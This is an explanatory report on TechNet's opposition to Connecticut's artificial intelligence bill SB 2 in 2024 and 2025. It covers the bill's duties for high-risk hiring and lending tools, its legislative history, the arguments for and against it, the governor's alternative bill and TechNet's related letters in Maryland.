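# TechNet's opposition to Connecticut's artificial intelligence bill, SB 2 (2024 and 2025)

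## What was Connecticut's SB 2, and what happened to it?

TechNet, a national trade association of technology companies, opposed the main regulatory provisions of Senate Bill 2 (SB 2), a Connecticut bill on artificial intelligence, in 2024 and 2025. The state Senate passed the bill both times. Governor Ned Lamont then made his opposition known, and the House of Representatives never voted on the bill, so it did not become law in either year.

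SB 2 refers to two bills, both titled "An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence". Senator James Maroney, a Democrat from Milford, brought one in 2024 and the other in 2025. He co-chaired the General Law Committee, the joint House and Senate committee that held the hearings. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that Senate leaders used the low number to mark the bill as a priority of the Democratic majority.

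SB 2 mainly concerned AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or health care. Its supporters worried that a system trained on past decisions could learn and repeat past discrimination without anyone intending it. Connecticut already required its executive and judicial branches to do an impact assessment before using an AI system. SB 2 would have extended a similar idea to private businesses.

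TechNet lobbies in Washington and in state capitals. Its membership has included Google, Meta and Amazon, all of which build AI systems. Christopher Gilrein spoke for it in Hartford, the state capital, and also sat on the AI Working Group, a body that Connecticut set up in 2023 to recommend AI policy. TechNet therefore had a seat in the discussions that came before the bill. According to CBIA's *Committee Approves Amended Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2024), the committee's text contained many of the group's consensus items, though not all. (CBIA is the Connecticut Business & Industry Association, a statewide business lobby and a critic of the bill.)

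### The 2024 bill, followed through one hiring decision

Suppose a Connecticut manufacturer with 60 employees buys software that scores job applications, and its hiring manager interviews the ten applicants with the highest scores. Under SB 2, the software company would be the "developer", the manufacturer the "deployer", and each applicant a "consumer", a term that covered any resident of the state.

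The fullest available text of the scheme is the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the version the General Law Committee approved on 12 March 2024. The Senate changed parts of it before passing it on 24 April. CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024) describes the Senate's version and quotes its key definitions.

Most of the duties applied only if the scoring tool was "high-risk". To qualify, it had to bear on a "consequential decision", meaning one with a material legal or similar effect on a person's access to things such as work, credit, housing or insurance. Hiring clearly counted. Under the committee's text, someone also had to have specifically developed and marketed the tool, or substantially modified it, to make such a decision or be a "controlling factor" in it, a term the text did not define. The manufacturer could have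 argued that the score only sorted the applications and that the manager controlled the hiring. An applicant ranked fortieth, whose file nobody opened, could have argued that the score had controlled the decision.

By 24 April the test was whether the system, once in use, made the decision or was a "substantial factor" in it. This broader test would fairly clearly have covered the scoring tool, and perhaps also a general chatbot that a manager used to rank résumés, even though nobody had marketed the chatbot for hiring.

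The committee's text would have required the software company, from 1 July 2025, to use "reasonable care" to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The committee defined this as unjustified differential treatment or impact on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. Because the definition includes impact, it could cover a tool that marks people down for gaps in employment, and so rejects more women, even if the tool is never given an applicant's sex.

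The company also had to hand over documents with the tool:

- a statement of its intended uses
- its known limitations, including any risk of discrimination
- the type of data used in training, and the checks made on that data for bias
- how the company had tested the tool and what it had done to reduce the risks
- how a person would use or monitor the tool when it fed into a decision

The software company also had to give the manufacturer whatever information the manufacturer needed for its own assessment, and publish a summary of its high-risk products. If the company learned that its tool had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to tell state officials and its known customers. It did not have to disclose trade secrets.

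The manufacturer had a separate duty of reasonable care. Before using the tool, it needed a risk management policy that named the people and procedures for finding and eliminating discrimination. The policy had to be reasonable given the company's size and a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

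The manufacturer then had to complete a written impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, data inputs, outputs and performance, whether it posed a risk of discrimination, and what the company had done about that risk. A substantial modification required a new assessment within 90 days, and every tool needed a yearly review. The committee allowed one assessment to cover several comparable tools, and an assessment done under another law counted if it was similar enough.

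The manufacturer would have had to notify applicants about the tool by the time it used the tool on them. The notice had to give the tool's purpose, the nature of the decision, a contact at the company and a plain-language description, including what part humans played. By CBIA's account, the Senate's version would also have required the manufacturer to tell each rejected applicant the principal reason for the decision, how much AI contributed to it, and what data was used and where it came from. The applicant could also have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible.

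The Connecticut General Assembly's first draft, of 21 February 2024, would have let the attorney general enforce the bill. The committee added the commissioner of consumer protection as an enforcer and gave the state's human rights commission a role in cases against deployers. In its summary of the Senate's version, CBIA mentions only the attorney general. The committee's text ruled out private lawsuits under the new rules, so a rejected applicant could not have used them to sue the manufacturer or the software company.

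The committee's text also gave companies time to fix violations. Until 30 June 2026, officials who thought a violation could be fixed had to send a notice and wait 60 days before going to court. After that date, they could choose whether to offer the company a chance to fix it. The Senate's version also gave companies 60 days to fix violations.

The most important protection for business was the "rebuttable presumption". If the attorney general sued the manufacturer because the tool rejected older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones, the court would presume that the manufacturer had used reasonable care, provided it had adopted its policy, completed its assessment and given its notices. The attorney general would then have to show otherwise. A company that followed the NIST framework, found a violation itself and cured it within 60 days had a further defence, though it had to prove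 that it qualified.

The Senate added an exception for deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees that did not train the system on their own data. Our manufacturer has a few too many workers to qualify. CBIA complained that the exception would not help even smaller firms, because hiring software needs tuning with an employer's own data and the bill did not define "training". The complaint about the missing definition is fair, but a firm with 40 employees that bought a finished product and never tuned it would have had a good claim to the exception.

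The committee's 2024 text also applied to more than high-risk systems. From January 2026, developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie other products, would have had to keep technical documentation, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. An exemption covered many open-source models. Other sections would have required labels on AI-generated content and a disclosure to people interacting with an AI system.

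### The parts that drew less dispute

Much of SB 2 did not regulate companies. Both years' bills included an online AI academy, worker training and a new crime of spreading AI-made intimate images of people without their consent. The 2024 bill also prohibited certain deceptive AI media in elections. The 2025 bill added plans for a regulatory "sandbox", a supervised setting where companies could test new systems.

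Critics also objected to these parts, but mostly on points of detail. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's committee report on the 2025 bill, the public defender's office wanted the intimate-image section deleted, partly because it made sending such an image to more than one person a felony. Lamont's commissioner for economic development opposed the regulatory sections but supported the "economic development spirit" of the rest.

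### Colorado's similar law

Colorado enacted a closely similar law in May 2024. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), from the Connecticut General Assembly's research office, describes that law as similar to SB 2. The Connecticut Senate had already voted on the 2024 bill when Colorado's law was enacted, so calling that bill "Colorado-style" gets the order wrong. Both states' legislatures were considering their bills that spring, and only Connecticut's 2025 bill had an enacted Colorado law to follow.

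### What changed in 2025

Maroney's second bill kept the same structure and set 1 October 2026 as the date for the main duties. The main addition in its first draft was the "integrator", a business that neither builds nor substantially modifies a high-risk system but puts it into its own product. For example, a third company might sell our manufacturer a payroll and hiring package that includes the scoring tool. The 2024 definitions did not clearly cover such a company. The 2025 bill would have given it its own duty of reasonable care and required it to have a binding contract with the developer specifying which of them would supply the documents.

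Two other features of the 2025 bill had already appeared in 2024. The committee's 2025 text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, but these were lighter than the ones in the committee's 2024 text. They applied only to models that a high-risk system could use, and consisted mainly of giving customers the information they needed to comply. The 2025 text also included a right to an explanation and an appeal, as the bill the Senate passed in April 2024 had, but it allowed an appeal only if the decision rested on inaccurate personal data. An applicant could have appealed if she was marked down for lacking a degree she in fact held, but not if she simply thought the score unfair.

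Several other changes reduced companies' obligations. The bill now defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" rather than "unjustified" treatment or impact. Developers and deployers had to report discrimination to the attorney general only when it had affected at least 1,000 consumers. The committee also let a deployer, such as a 60-person manufacturer, pass most of its duties to the developer by contract if, among other conditions, the deployer did not train the system exclusively on its own data.

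The drafters also added a definition of "substantial factor". An AI output counted if it altered the outcome of the decision, but not if a person involved in the processing had meaningfully considered the data and had the authority to change the result. The bill might therefore not have covered a scoring tool if a manager carefully read the files behind the scores.

### What the Senate took out

Most of this was removed before the Senate voted. On 14 May 2025, Maroney first announced that the sections on algorithmic discrimination would encourage companies to act instead of requiring them to, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. Hours later he removed those sections. The Senate then adopted an amendment that replaced the bill's entire text.

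The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's official analysis, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists the parts removed from the bill: the duty of reasonable care, the provisions on developers, integrators and general-purpose models, and the rules on synthetic content. After these removals, the software company in our example would not have had to give anyone a set of documents, and the manufacturer would not have needed a risk management policy or an impact assessment.

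It would still have had to tell applicants before the decision that it was using a high-risk system, and for what purpose. After a rejection, it would have had to give the main reasons, allow corrections and hear an appeal if the decision was based on wrong personal data. Only the attorney general could have enforced these rules, under the state's unfair trade practices law, and private suits would have remained barred.

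The shorter bill was broader than the committee's in two ways. It now counted an AI output as a substantial factor if the output assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, and the official analysis lists no exception for human review. It also dropped the exemption for small employers. CBIA's *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) objected that the amendment had removed every exemption except one tied to the federal health privacy law. That slightly overstates the change, since the analysis also lists an exemption for people carrying out federal contracts, but neither exemption would have helped an ordinary manufacturer. The amendment did narrow the bill by removing insurance and health care from the list of consequential decisions.

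### Timeline of the two sessions

The 2024 dates below come from Open States' *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the 2025 dates come from the Connecticut General Assembly's bill history. The 2024 Senate tally is from LegiScan's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the 2025 tally is from Government Technology. The Senate vote split on party lines in 2024, with every Republican opposed, but was bipartisan in 2025.

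| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | General Law Committee holds its public hearing |
| 12 March 2024 | General Law Committee approves a substitute text, unanimously |
| 17 April 2024 | Senate adopts a first amendment and sends the bill to the Judiciary Committee |
| 22 April 2024 | Judiciary Committee approves it |
| 24 April 2024 | Senate adopts a second amendment and passes the bill, 24–12 |
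| 25 April 2024 | Bill goes on the House calendar and dies there without a vote |
| 26 February 2025 | General Law Committee holds its hearing on the new bill |
| 21 March 2025 | General Law Committee approves a substitute text |
| 6 May 2025 | Judiciary Committee approves it |
| 12 May 2025 | Appropriations Committee approves it |
| 14 May 2025 | Senate replaces the text and passes the bill, 32–4, shortly before midnight |
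| 16 May 2025 | Bill goes on the House calendar and again gets no vote |

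## Why did TechNet oppose the 2024 bill?

TechNet objected to the part of the 2024 bill that regulated private companies and asked the legislature to wait before passing it. Christopher Gilrein made the request at the General Law Committee's hearing on 29 February 2024. A week later, CBIA's *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill* (2024) quoted extracts from his testimony. CBIA, which had its own concerns about the same sections, chose the extracts, so Gilrein may have made other points that day.

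He asked the committee to hold sections 1 to 7 until the next session. Those sections contained the definitions, the duties of developers and deployers, the rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), and the attorney general's powers. The AI academy, the worker training and the provisions on deceptive media could still have gone ahead, so TechNet was asking for less than the defeat of the whole bill. But without sections 1 to 7, employers could have kept scoring job applicants as before.

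TechNet wanted legislators to settle the standards before enacting anything. Maroney expected to revise the law as the technology changed, and told CT Mirror (2024), a nonprofit news site, that legislators would have to "come back and tweak it every year". The bill would also have given companies until 1 July 2025 to prepare for its duties on high-risk systems, and six months longer for those on generative AI.

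### What the AI Working Group had recommended

Gilrein told the committee that sections 1 to 7 were "far more extensive than what the task force recommended". He had sat on that task force, the AI Working Group, which Maroney co-chaired. Its remit covered private companies as well as state government. According to CT Mirror, its 21 members included computing and policy experts and the heads of state agencies. It met seven times, heard more than 20 speakers and produced a 255-page report.

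The group recommended that Connecticut align any law regulating AI with the relevant global standard. It wanted action against election deepfakes and non-consensual intimate images, and wanted the people who create and distribute AI models to be responsible for the content those models produce. It would have exempted some scientific research, and perhaps open-source models that met transparency requirements. It also proposed a permanent advisory committee and a single contact in the state's economic development department for AI businesses.

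None of this is an impact assessment or a notice to job applicants. CBIA reported that the group reached no consensus on rules for the private sector. Maroney was already considering such rules while the group was working. In Hartford Business Journal's *Connecticut moving toward state regulation of AI use in private industry*, he described rules that would have developers and employers test their systems and certify that they had done so. The attorney general would enforce the rules.

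The day after the hearing, the Connecticut Nurses Association's *Legislative Update* (2024) described the bill as largely reflecting the group's recommendations. Gilrein's factual claim is compatible with that description, and it is correct. The training programmes and the deepfake provisions followed the group's report, but the detailed duties on companies went well beyond it.

The group's failure to agree on private-sector rules is less convincing as a reason to wait. The group only advised the legislature, and failing to agree on rules is not the same as recommending against them. If legislators could act only where the whole group agreed, any member, including TechNet, could have kept a subject out of the law by withholding agreement. CBIA's lobbyist, Wyatt Bosworth, made a more practical version of the argument when he told the Hartford Business Journal that the rules needed "buy-in"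 from business, which should take part in developing them. But TechNet did take part, and the group still did not agree on private-sector rules.

### Whether the duty of care was "strict"

Gilrein also said that the sections would "establish a strict duty of care", which is wrong if read literally. Strict liability usually means that a defendant is liable however careful it was, as the maker of a defective product can be. The draft before the hearing required reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and only against risks of discrimination that a company knew about or could reasonably have foreseen. A company that followed the listed steps would also have benefited from the rebuttable presumption. If a software company had tested its hiring tool sensibly and the tool still disadvantaged older applicants, that result alone would not have put the company in breach of the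 duty.

He may have meant only that the rules were rigid, which was a stronger argument. Taking the listed steps earned a company the presumption, but the steps were also mandatory, and skipping any of them was an unfair trade practice. A manufacturer whose tool treated everyone fairly could still have broken the law by not writing an impact assessment. The manufacturer's policy also had to set out how it would "eliminate" foreseeable risks of discrimination, a standard few statistical tools could meet if a court read the word literally.

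The complaint best fits Section 4, on generative AI. That section also used the standard of reasonable care and offered a presumption, but it covered far more than discrimination. Developers would have had to guard against deceptive trade practices, invasions of privacy, infringements of intellectual property, and emotional, financial or reputational injury of a kind for which state law already gave a remedy. Unlike a hiring tool, which an employer buys for one job, a general chatbot has thousands of uses, and its developer would have had to consider the foreseeable harms in all of them.

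The same section supports Gilrein's statement that the bill created "new technical standards". Unless an open-source exemption applied, the developer of a general-purpose model had to achieve "appropriate levels" of several qualities, including predictability, interpretability (how well people can understand why a model produces what it does) and corrigibility (how readily people can correct it). The draft defined none of these, and researchers had no agreed way of measuring them, so a developer could not have known in advance what level would count as appropriate.

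### Waiting for the federal government

Gilrein argued for delay mainly because of federal work on AI. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Gilrein said federal agencies were already working under it on transparency, explainability and bias, the same subjects that sections 1 to 7 of the bill addressed. Chloe Autio, an independent AI adviser quoted by CT Mirror, said the order involved more than 150 directives across 70 agencies.

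An executive order directs federal agencies and does not by itself require a Connecticut manufacturer to assess its hiring software or tell applicants about it. A general duty of that kind would have required an act of Congress, and Congress had held hearings on AI and considered several bills without passing one. The federal action TechNet proposed waiting for was mostly guidance, which might have informed a state law but could not have replaced it.

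Maroney and his allies in other states did not expect Congress to act. Pluribus News' *Conn. Sen. James Maroney, AI working group co-founder* reported that lawmakers from more than half the states met in late 2023 and began work on common definitions, assuming that Congress would not act first. One of Maroney's Republican allies, the Texas state representative Giovanni Capriglione, told News 12 Connecticut that the federal government "is not going to come up with their plan". In an April statement released by the Connecticut Senate Democrats (2024), Maroney pointed to social media. He said that 15 years of light regulation had let new technologies do harm as well as good, and that "we can't wait to act".

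Connecticut's next session opened on 8 January 2025, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January. If the committee had followed TechNet's advice to wait, legislators would have returned to sections 1 to 7 just as the federal process they had waited for lost its legal basis. Gilrein could not have known this in February 2024, but he knew that a presidential election was eight months away and that any president can revoke a predecessor's order.

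Some federal work on AI standards continued. NIST had published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before Biden's order and at the direction of Congress, so the revocation left it in place. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute it had set up within NIST, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The next month, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Federal standards work now focused less on bias, which was the main concern of SB 2.

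In the early summer of 2025, Congress debated whether to stop states from regulating AI. On 1 July, the US Senate struck out a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI rules, which favoured Maroney's side of this argument. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) gives his reaction that day.

### Conflicting standards and competitiveness

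Gilrein also argued that Connecticut might accidentally adopt standards that differed from national and international ones, and become less competitive as a result. He cited the AI Working Group's recommendation that the state align itself with such standards.

The drafters had tried to avoid a conflict with existing standards. The draft tied a deployer's risk management policy to the latest version of the NIST framework or a recognised alternative, so NIST's updates would have changed Connecticut's benchmark without a new vote. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties nonprofit, noted that the draft also took its definition of an "AI system" from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose definition many legislatures had borrowed.

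This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. NIST wrote its framework as voluntary advice on managing risk, and SB 2 would have given that advice weight in court. Connecticut would also have added its own requirements for notices to applicants, the contents of impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, so a company that already followed NIST's framework would still have had more to do.

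TechNet's appeal to international standards does little to support its case. CT Mirror identified the European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved two weeks after the hearing, as the most relevant global standard. The act treats many hiring and credit-scoring systems as high-risk and requires developers to show that these systems conform to its rules before selling them. Aligning with Europe would almost certainly have required Connecticut to regulate private companies.

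The United States had no national law for the bill to conflict with, but companies feared a patchwork of differing state laws. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) reported that Maroney had written his bill with help from an informal group of dozens of legislators who wanted to avoid such a patchwork. By September 2024 he was working on common standards with lawmakers from 46 other states, according to CT Mirror (2024). Even if lawmakers agree on definitions, they can still pass different laws, or none.

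Colorado passed a law much like SB 2 in 2024, and its experience gives TechNet's caution some support, because it suggests that a state that acts early may well have to redo its work. The Durango Herald reported that the law had never gone into effect and that the legislature had postponed it to June 2026 because of disagreements over how to balance consumer protection with innovation and workability. A group appointed by the governor then proposed a new way to implement it. However, the reported problem was that the law was hard to make workable, not that it differed from other states' laws.

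On competitiveness, the extracts of Gilrein's testimony do not estimate what the bill would have cost. The draft protected Connecticut residents and applied to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based. A hiring-software company in Hartford would not have avoided the bill's requirements by moving to Boston if it kept selling to Connecticut employers. More plausibly, some vendors would have stopped selling in such a small state, or employers there would have paid more for their software.

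The industry was divided. Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* reported in April that Microsoft and IBM favoured the bill and that Google, by Maroney's account, had moved from opposed to neutral. A business supporter quoted by the sponsors' press office (Connecticut Senate Democrats, 2024) said that clear rules would "foster growth, not impede it", but offered no more evidence than TechNet did. The bill never became law, so nobody could measure its effect on investment.

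### Critics who found the bill too weak

Other groups told the committee that the draft required too little of companies. The Center for Democracy & Technology focused on the "controlling factor" test, under which the main duties applied only if an AI system made or controlled a decision. The group argued that vendors almost always describe their tools as aids to human judgment, and that employers always say a person has the final word. A developer could have escaped the law by putting a disclaimer in its marketing, and an employer by having a manager rubber-stamp the system's ranking.

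A company that considered itself exempt also would not have had to tell anyone it used the tool. The group pointed to New York City's law on AI in hiring, which has a similar limit. Researchers from Cornell, Consumer Reports and Data & Society had found few companies carrying out the audits or making the disclosures the city required. The group wanted SB 2 to cover any system that "makes, or assists in making" a consequential decision.

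The group went a little too far in saying that companies could exempt themselves unilaterally. The attorney general could still have investigated and asked a court to find that the software had controlled the decision. But the attorney general would have needed a reason to investigate, and an applicant who never learned that software had ranked her fortieth could not have provided one. If the group was even half right, it is hard to call the bill strict.

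The group also wanted independent auditors to do the impact assessments, because some vendors had published misleading assessments of their own products. It asked for a ban on using a tool until the company had dealt with any risk of discrimination that the assessment found. Under its proposals, people would have received an explanation within 14 days of a decision and could have asked for a process that did not use the tool. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports wanted individuals to be able to sue. It also wanted to extend the broad duty of care in section 4, the part of the bill that best fitted TechNet's complaint, to the developers of decision tools.

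But the Center for Democracy & Technology was close to TechNet on timing. It advised the committee to take several more months, or another year if needed, rather than pass a bill that muddled existing civil rights law. TechNet wanted to wait for federal agencies to finish their standards, while the Center wanted advocates for workers and consumers to have time to improve the text. A year's delay might have satisfied both, but they would then have asked for very different bills.

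Without waiting, the committee approved an amended bill on 12 March that still contained the regulatory sections. CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) reported on 19 April that the general framework remained intact despite major changes.

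## What did TechNet object to in 2025?

Christopher Gilrein spoke against the new SB 2 at the General Law Committee's hearing on 26 February 2025. He said TechNet wanted to avoid overburdening a "nascent industry" and forcing companies to disclose proprietary information. He also objected to public reports that told consumers little. He wanted the state to use existing laws and frameworks instead of adding a confusing new layer. Miller (2025) quoted him that evening in *Tech industry, governor oppose Connecticut AI bias proposal despite changes*, an article for MLex, a regulatory news service.

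The quotation is three sentences from a hearing that lasted more than six hours. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) summarises dozens of submissions on the bill but has no entry for TechNet. Miller also wrote that Lamont had vetoed the 2024 bill. The bill never reached Lamont, but that mistake is no reason to doubt a direct quotation.

Gilrein responded to the pre-hearing draft, which was stricter in several places than the text the committee approved on 21 March.

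### Burdens on a young industry

Gilrein did not say in the quoted remarks what the bill would cost. The only estimate in the committee's report, about $224 million for compliance in Connecticut, came from Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group. Its witness, Brianna January, explained her method to the committee, but the report omits the explanation, so it is unclear which companies she counted, what she assumed each would spend, and whether the total covered one year or several. These details matter because $224 million might be manageable if spread across every employer, lender and landlord in the state, but would be a serious burden if it fell on a few hundred software companies.

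The Connecticut General Assembly's draft required a lot of paperwork, especially from developers of general-purpose models. Unless an exemption applied, they would have had to document how they trained and tested a model, where the data came from and how they selected the data. They would have had to review this documentation at least once a year, even if nobody used the model for hiring or lending. The committee dropped most of these requirements in March.

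Employers and recruiters also objected. CBIA and a regional chamber of commerce asked for an exemption for small businesses. The American Staffing Association said its members could not notify everyone whose résumé their software had screened. That is convincing for an agency that searches résumés posted online, but less so for one that receives applications that include an email address.

Some companies that would have had to comply were less concerned than TechNet. Workday sells human resources software, so it could have been the "developer" in our hiring example. It supported the bill's framework, including the duties of care, and asked for amendments. The head of VRSim, a small Connecticut company, said he already budgeted for AI testing and that the bill kept extra costs down by limiting the required tests to bias.

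The committee's text also offered young companies some help. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025), a company in the regulatory sandbox could have tested its system for up to 18 months without meeting the bill's requirements. The attorney general would also have had to run an assistance programme for small businesses. The word "nascent" fits generative AI better than credit scoring, which lenders have used for decades.

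### Who would have seen proprietary information

In the hiring example, the software company would have made its fullest disclosures to its customer, the manufacturer. The documents were much the same as in 2024 and did not include source code or the training data itself.

The public would have received much less. The software company would have published a statement describing the types of high-risk systems it sold and how it managed the risk of discrimination. The manufacturer would have published a similar statement about the systems it used and the information it collected. The attorney general could have demanded the fuller documents during an investigation, but the companies could have marked the trade secrets in them to prevent those secrets from being released under public records requests.

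The draft also let the software company omit from its required disclosures any trade secret, other legally protected information, or anything that would create a security risk for it. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research explained that a trade secret could be a formula, method, process or customer list. It had to have economic value because others did not know it, and the company had to make reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

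The formula that turns an application into a score would probably have qualified as a trade secret. It is less clear whether a test showing that the tool marked down older applicants would have qualified, and the manufacturer would have needed that result for its own assessment. The software company would have made the first decision about what to withhold. The draft required the manufacturer to tell an applicant if it withheld something from her as a trade secret and to explain why, but it did not require the software company to do the same for the manufacturer.

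This exemption addresses most of Gilrein's objection, at least for hiring tools and other high-risk systems. His objection is stronger where a deployer passed its duties to the developer by contract. A deployer could do this only if it made the developer's impact assessment available to consumers. If a software company agreed to do the manufacturer's paperwork, its competitors could therefore have seen its assessment, although the manufacturer could still have withheld any trade secrets in it.

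### Whether public reports would have helped consumers

Gilrein was partly right about the public statements. An applicant the software ranked fortieth would learn little from a web page saying that the manufacturer used hiring software and managed its risks.

EPIC (2025), a privacy nonprofit, told the committee that Connecticut residents had no way of knowing whether a company used AI to make decisions about them. It cited a Consumer Reports survey of 2,022 American adults, in which 83% said they would want to know what personal information an AI system had used in a decision about them, and 91% said they would want a way to correct mistakes. These figures support the bill's individual notices and its right to correct data, but do not show that people wanted general statements on company websites.

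Consumer Reports (2025) made an argument that applies better to the public statements. It said that consumer protection and civil rights laws "no doubt apply" to AI products, but that the systems are so opaque that cases are difficult to bring. Even if few applicants read a public statement, a lawyer, a journalist or the attorney general could at least learn from it which companies used such systems.

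Companies would also have had to publish the statements. EPIC cited the same New York City study that the Center for Democracy & Technology had cited in 2024, in which fewer than 20 of 391 employers had posted the required audits or notices. Like the Center, EPIC wanted SB 2 to cover any AI output that assisted in a decision. It added that people often underestimate how much a computer's recommendation influences them.

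David Deroches, a board member of the Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information, complained to the committee that the 2025 bill required fewer public disclosures than the previous year's draft and had weakened consumer protections to reduce the burden on business. He doubted that companies' trade secret claims were legitimate. He also objected to the 1,000-consumer threshold for reporting discrimination, which he said would let developers continue discriminating indefinitely.

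That goes too far, because the threshold applied only to reporting. Discrimination against 999 people could still have broken the law, and the attorney general could have acted on it. But the attorney general would have had to hear about it some other way, and our manufacturer might never reject 1,000 people in total.

The state's Freedom of Information Commission wanted the public to see the information that developers gave to deployers, perhaps through the state's open data website. Such disclosure would have been much closer to what Gilrein feared than anything in the bill.

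### The governor's alternative, SB 1249

Gilrein's preference for existing law resembled Governor Lamont's approach. Lamont had introduced his own bill, SB 1249, and his economic development commissioner, Daniel O'Keefe, told the committee that the state's anti-discrimination laws were already sufficient. Gilrein did not mention SB 1249 in the remarks that Miller quoted.

Under the main rule of SB 1249, as described in the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025), a person or company facing a civil or administrative claim generally could not defend itself by saying that an AI system had committed the act or helped with it. The rule covered claims about discrimination, unfair trade practices, contracts and personal injury. If our manufacturer's software had unlawfully rejected older applicants, the manufacturer could not have escaped liability by blaming the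 software.

SB 1249 also contained an exception for generative AI, which could have given a company a defence if it clearly told people that they were dealing with a generative AI system and not a human. This exception might have created a loophole, although Lamont presented the bill as closing potential loopholes.

EPIC (2025) joined other advocacy groups in opposing SB 1249. It said the bill didn't need to state that using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim, because nobody had ever doubted this, and that stating it might cause confusion. In a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America, the coalition argued that the bill shifted nearly all responsibility from developers to the Connecticut companies using their tools.

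The coalition's second point is stronger. Under SB 1249, the manufacturer would have been liable for a tool it could not properly inspect, and it would have gained no new right to documents that would have helped it check the tool. Relying on existing law in this way would have suited the companies that build AI better than the employers that buy it.

SB 1249 would also have left rejected applicants with the problem that Consumer Reports described, because they would still have had to suspect discrimination and find evidence of it. January, of Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 2 by arguing that nobody can determine whether a tool or a person caused a discriminatory outcome. That question would have mattered less under SB 1249, since the employer could not have blamed the tool.

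SB 2 would have left existing rights in place. The Connecticut Trial Lawyers Association supported it partly for that reason, giving the example of a person who could still sue under credit discrimination law if an AI lending system discriminated by gender. But a telecommunications association said the bill's right to examine the data behind a decision conflicted with rights already in the Connecticut Data Privacy Act, an example of the layering Gilrein complained about.

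Another witness, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, said the bill targeted hypothetical future harms. Maroney replied, "We are looking at actual harms," and pointed to housing discrimination by AI tools. EPIC's testimony cited a press report of a woman who sued after she was denied an apartment because of an AI-generated score. Her case supports Maroney's claim that the harms are real, but it also shows that people could already sue without SB 2 if they knew a score was involved.

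The committee approved SB 1249 by 20 votes to 1 on 21 March, the same day it approved SB 2. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Addressing Innovations in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official page for SB 1249, lists no action after the bill went on the Senate calendar on 9 April.

### TechNet's detailed requests in Maryland

TechNet gave much more detail that week in two letters to Maryland legislators, signed by Margaret Durkin, its regional director. The letters concern Maryland's bills and are not evidence of what Gilrein told Connecticut's committee, but they show how similar objections applied to specific clauses.

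In a letter of 25 February on Maryland's SB 936, TechNet (2025) called for deleting a whole set of disclosures by deployers. It said the information would probably confuse consumers, would expose trade secrets and might help foreign adversaries. In a letter of 28 February on HB 1331, TechNet (2025) said the disclosure duties directly conflicted with the bill's trade secret exemption. It proposed that companies provide summaries or categories of data.

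Connecticut's draft already met some of these concerns. Its trade secret exemption overrode the disclosure duties, and developers had to provide only "high-level summaries" of the types of training data. The committee's text also barred private lawsuits under the new rules, as TechNet wanted in Maryland. But TechNet wanted companies to always have 90 days to fix a violation, while Connecticut's text gave them 60 days and guaranteed that period only in the first year.

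Both letters called the phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact" vague, and Connecticut's bill used the same phrase. TechNet preferred to define algorithmic discrimination as using AI in a way that violates anti-discrimination law. This wording would have made it clearer that the bill created no new kind of discrimination, though the difference seems small, because treatment or impact is "unlawful" only if some law forbids it.

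The table compares some of TechNet's requests in Maryland with the draft of Connecticut's bill and the version the committee approved.

| TechNet's request in Maryland | Connecticut draft at the hearing | Connecticut committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Count only "deliberate and material" changes as modifications | "Deliberate change" | "Deliberate material change" |
| Use "system cards" in place of model and dataset cards | Model cards and dataset cards | System cards |
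| Describe how a system "is intended to" be used, not how it "should" be | "Should be used" | "Is intended to be used" |
| Remove a consumer's right to opt out | Right to opt out of automated decisions based on personal data | Notice of the opt-out right in existing privacy law |
| Replace "unlawful differential treatment or impact" | Included | Kept |
| Remove "at least as stringent as" from the test for alternative risk frameworks | Included | Kept |

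In the first four rows, Connecticut's wording moves closer to what TechNet wanted in Maryland, but this does not show that TechNet brought about the changes. Workday, the Business Software Alliance and the State Privacy and Security Coalition all asked Connecticut's committee to revise definitions. Similar wording was also circulating between states, and TechNet said it wanted Maryland's definitions to fit better with other states' proposed legislation.

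### What had changed since 2024

In 2024, Gilrein mainly asked legislators to wait for federal agencies to finish their work on AI. In his quoted remarks from 2025, he objected to the bill's requirements rather than its timing, and he did not mention the federal government. CT Mirror reported after the hearing that the argument for leaving AI to Congress and federal regulators had "all but disappeared" since Trump's election.

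In both Maryland letters, TechNet still promised to advocate a federal framework that would apply the same rules nationwide. It also told Maryland's senators that a working group was "the best first step" for a state considering AI regulation. Connecticut's working group had already reported, so TechNet could no longer make that argument there.

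## Did TechNet's opposition help to stop the bill?

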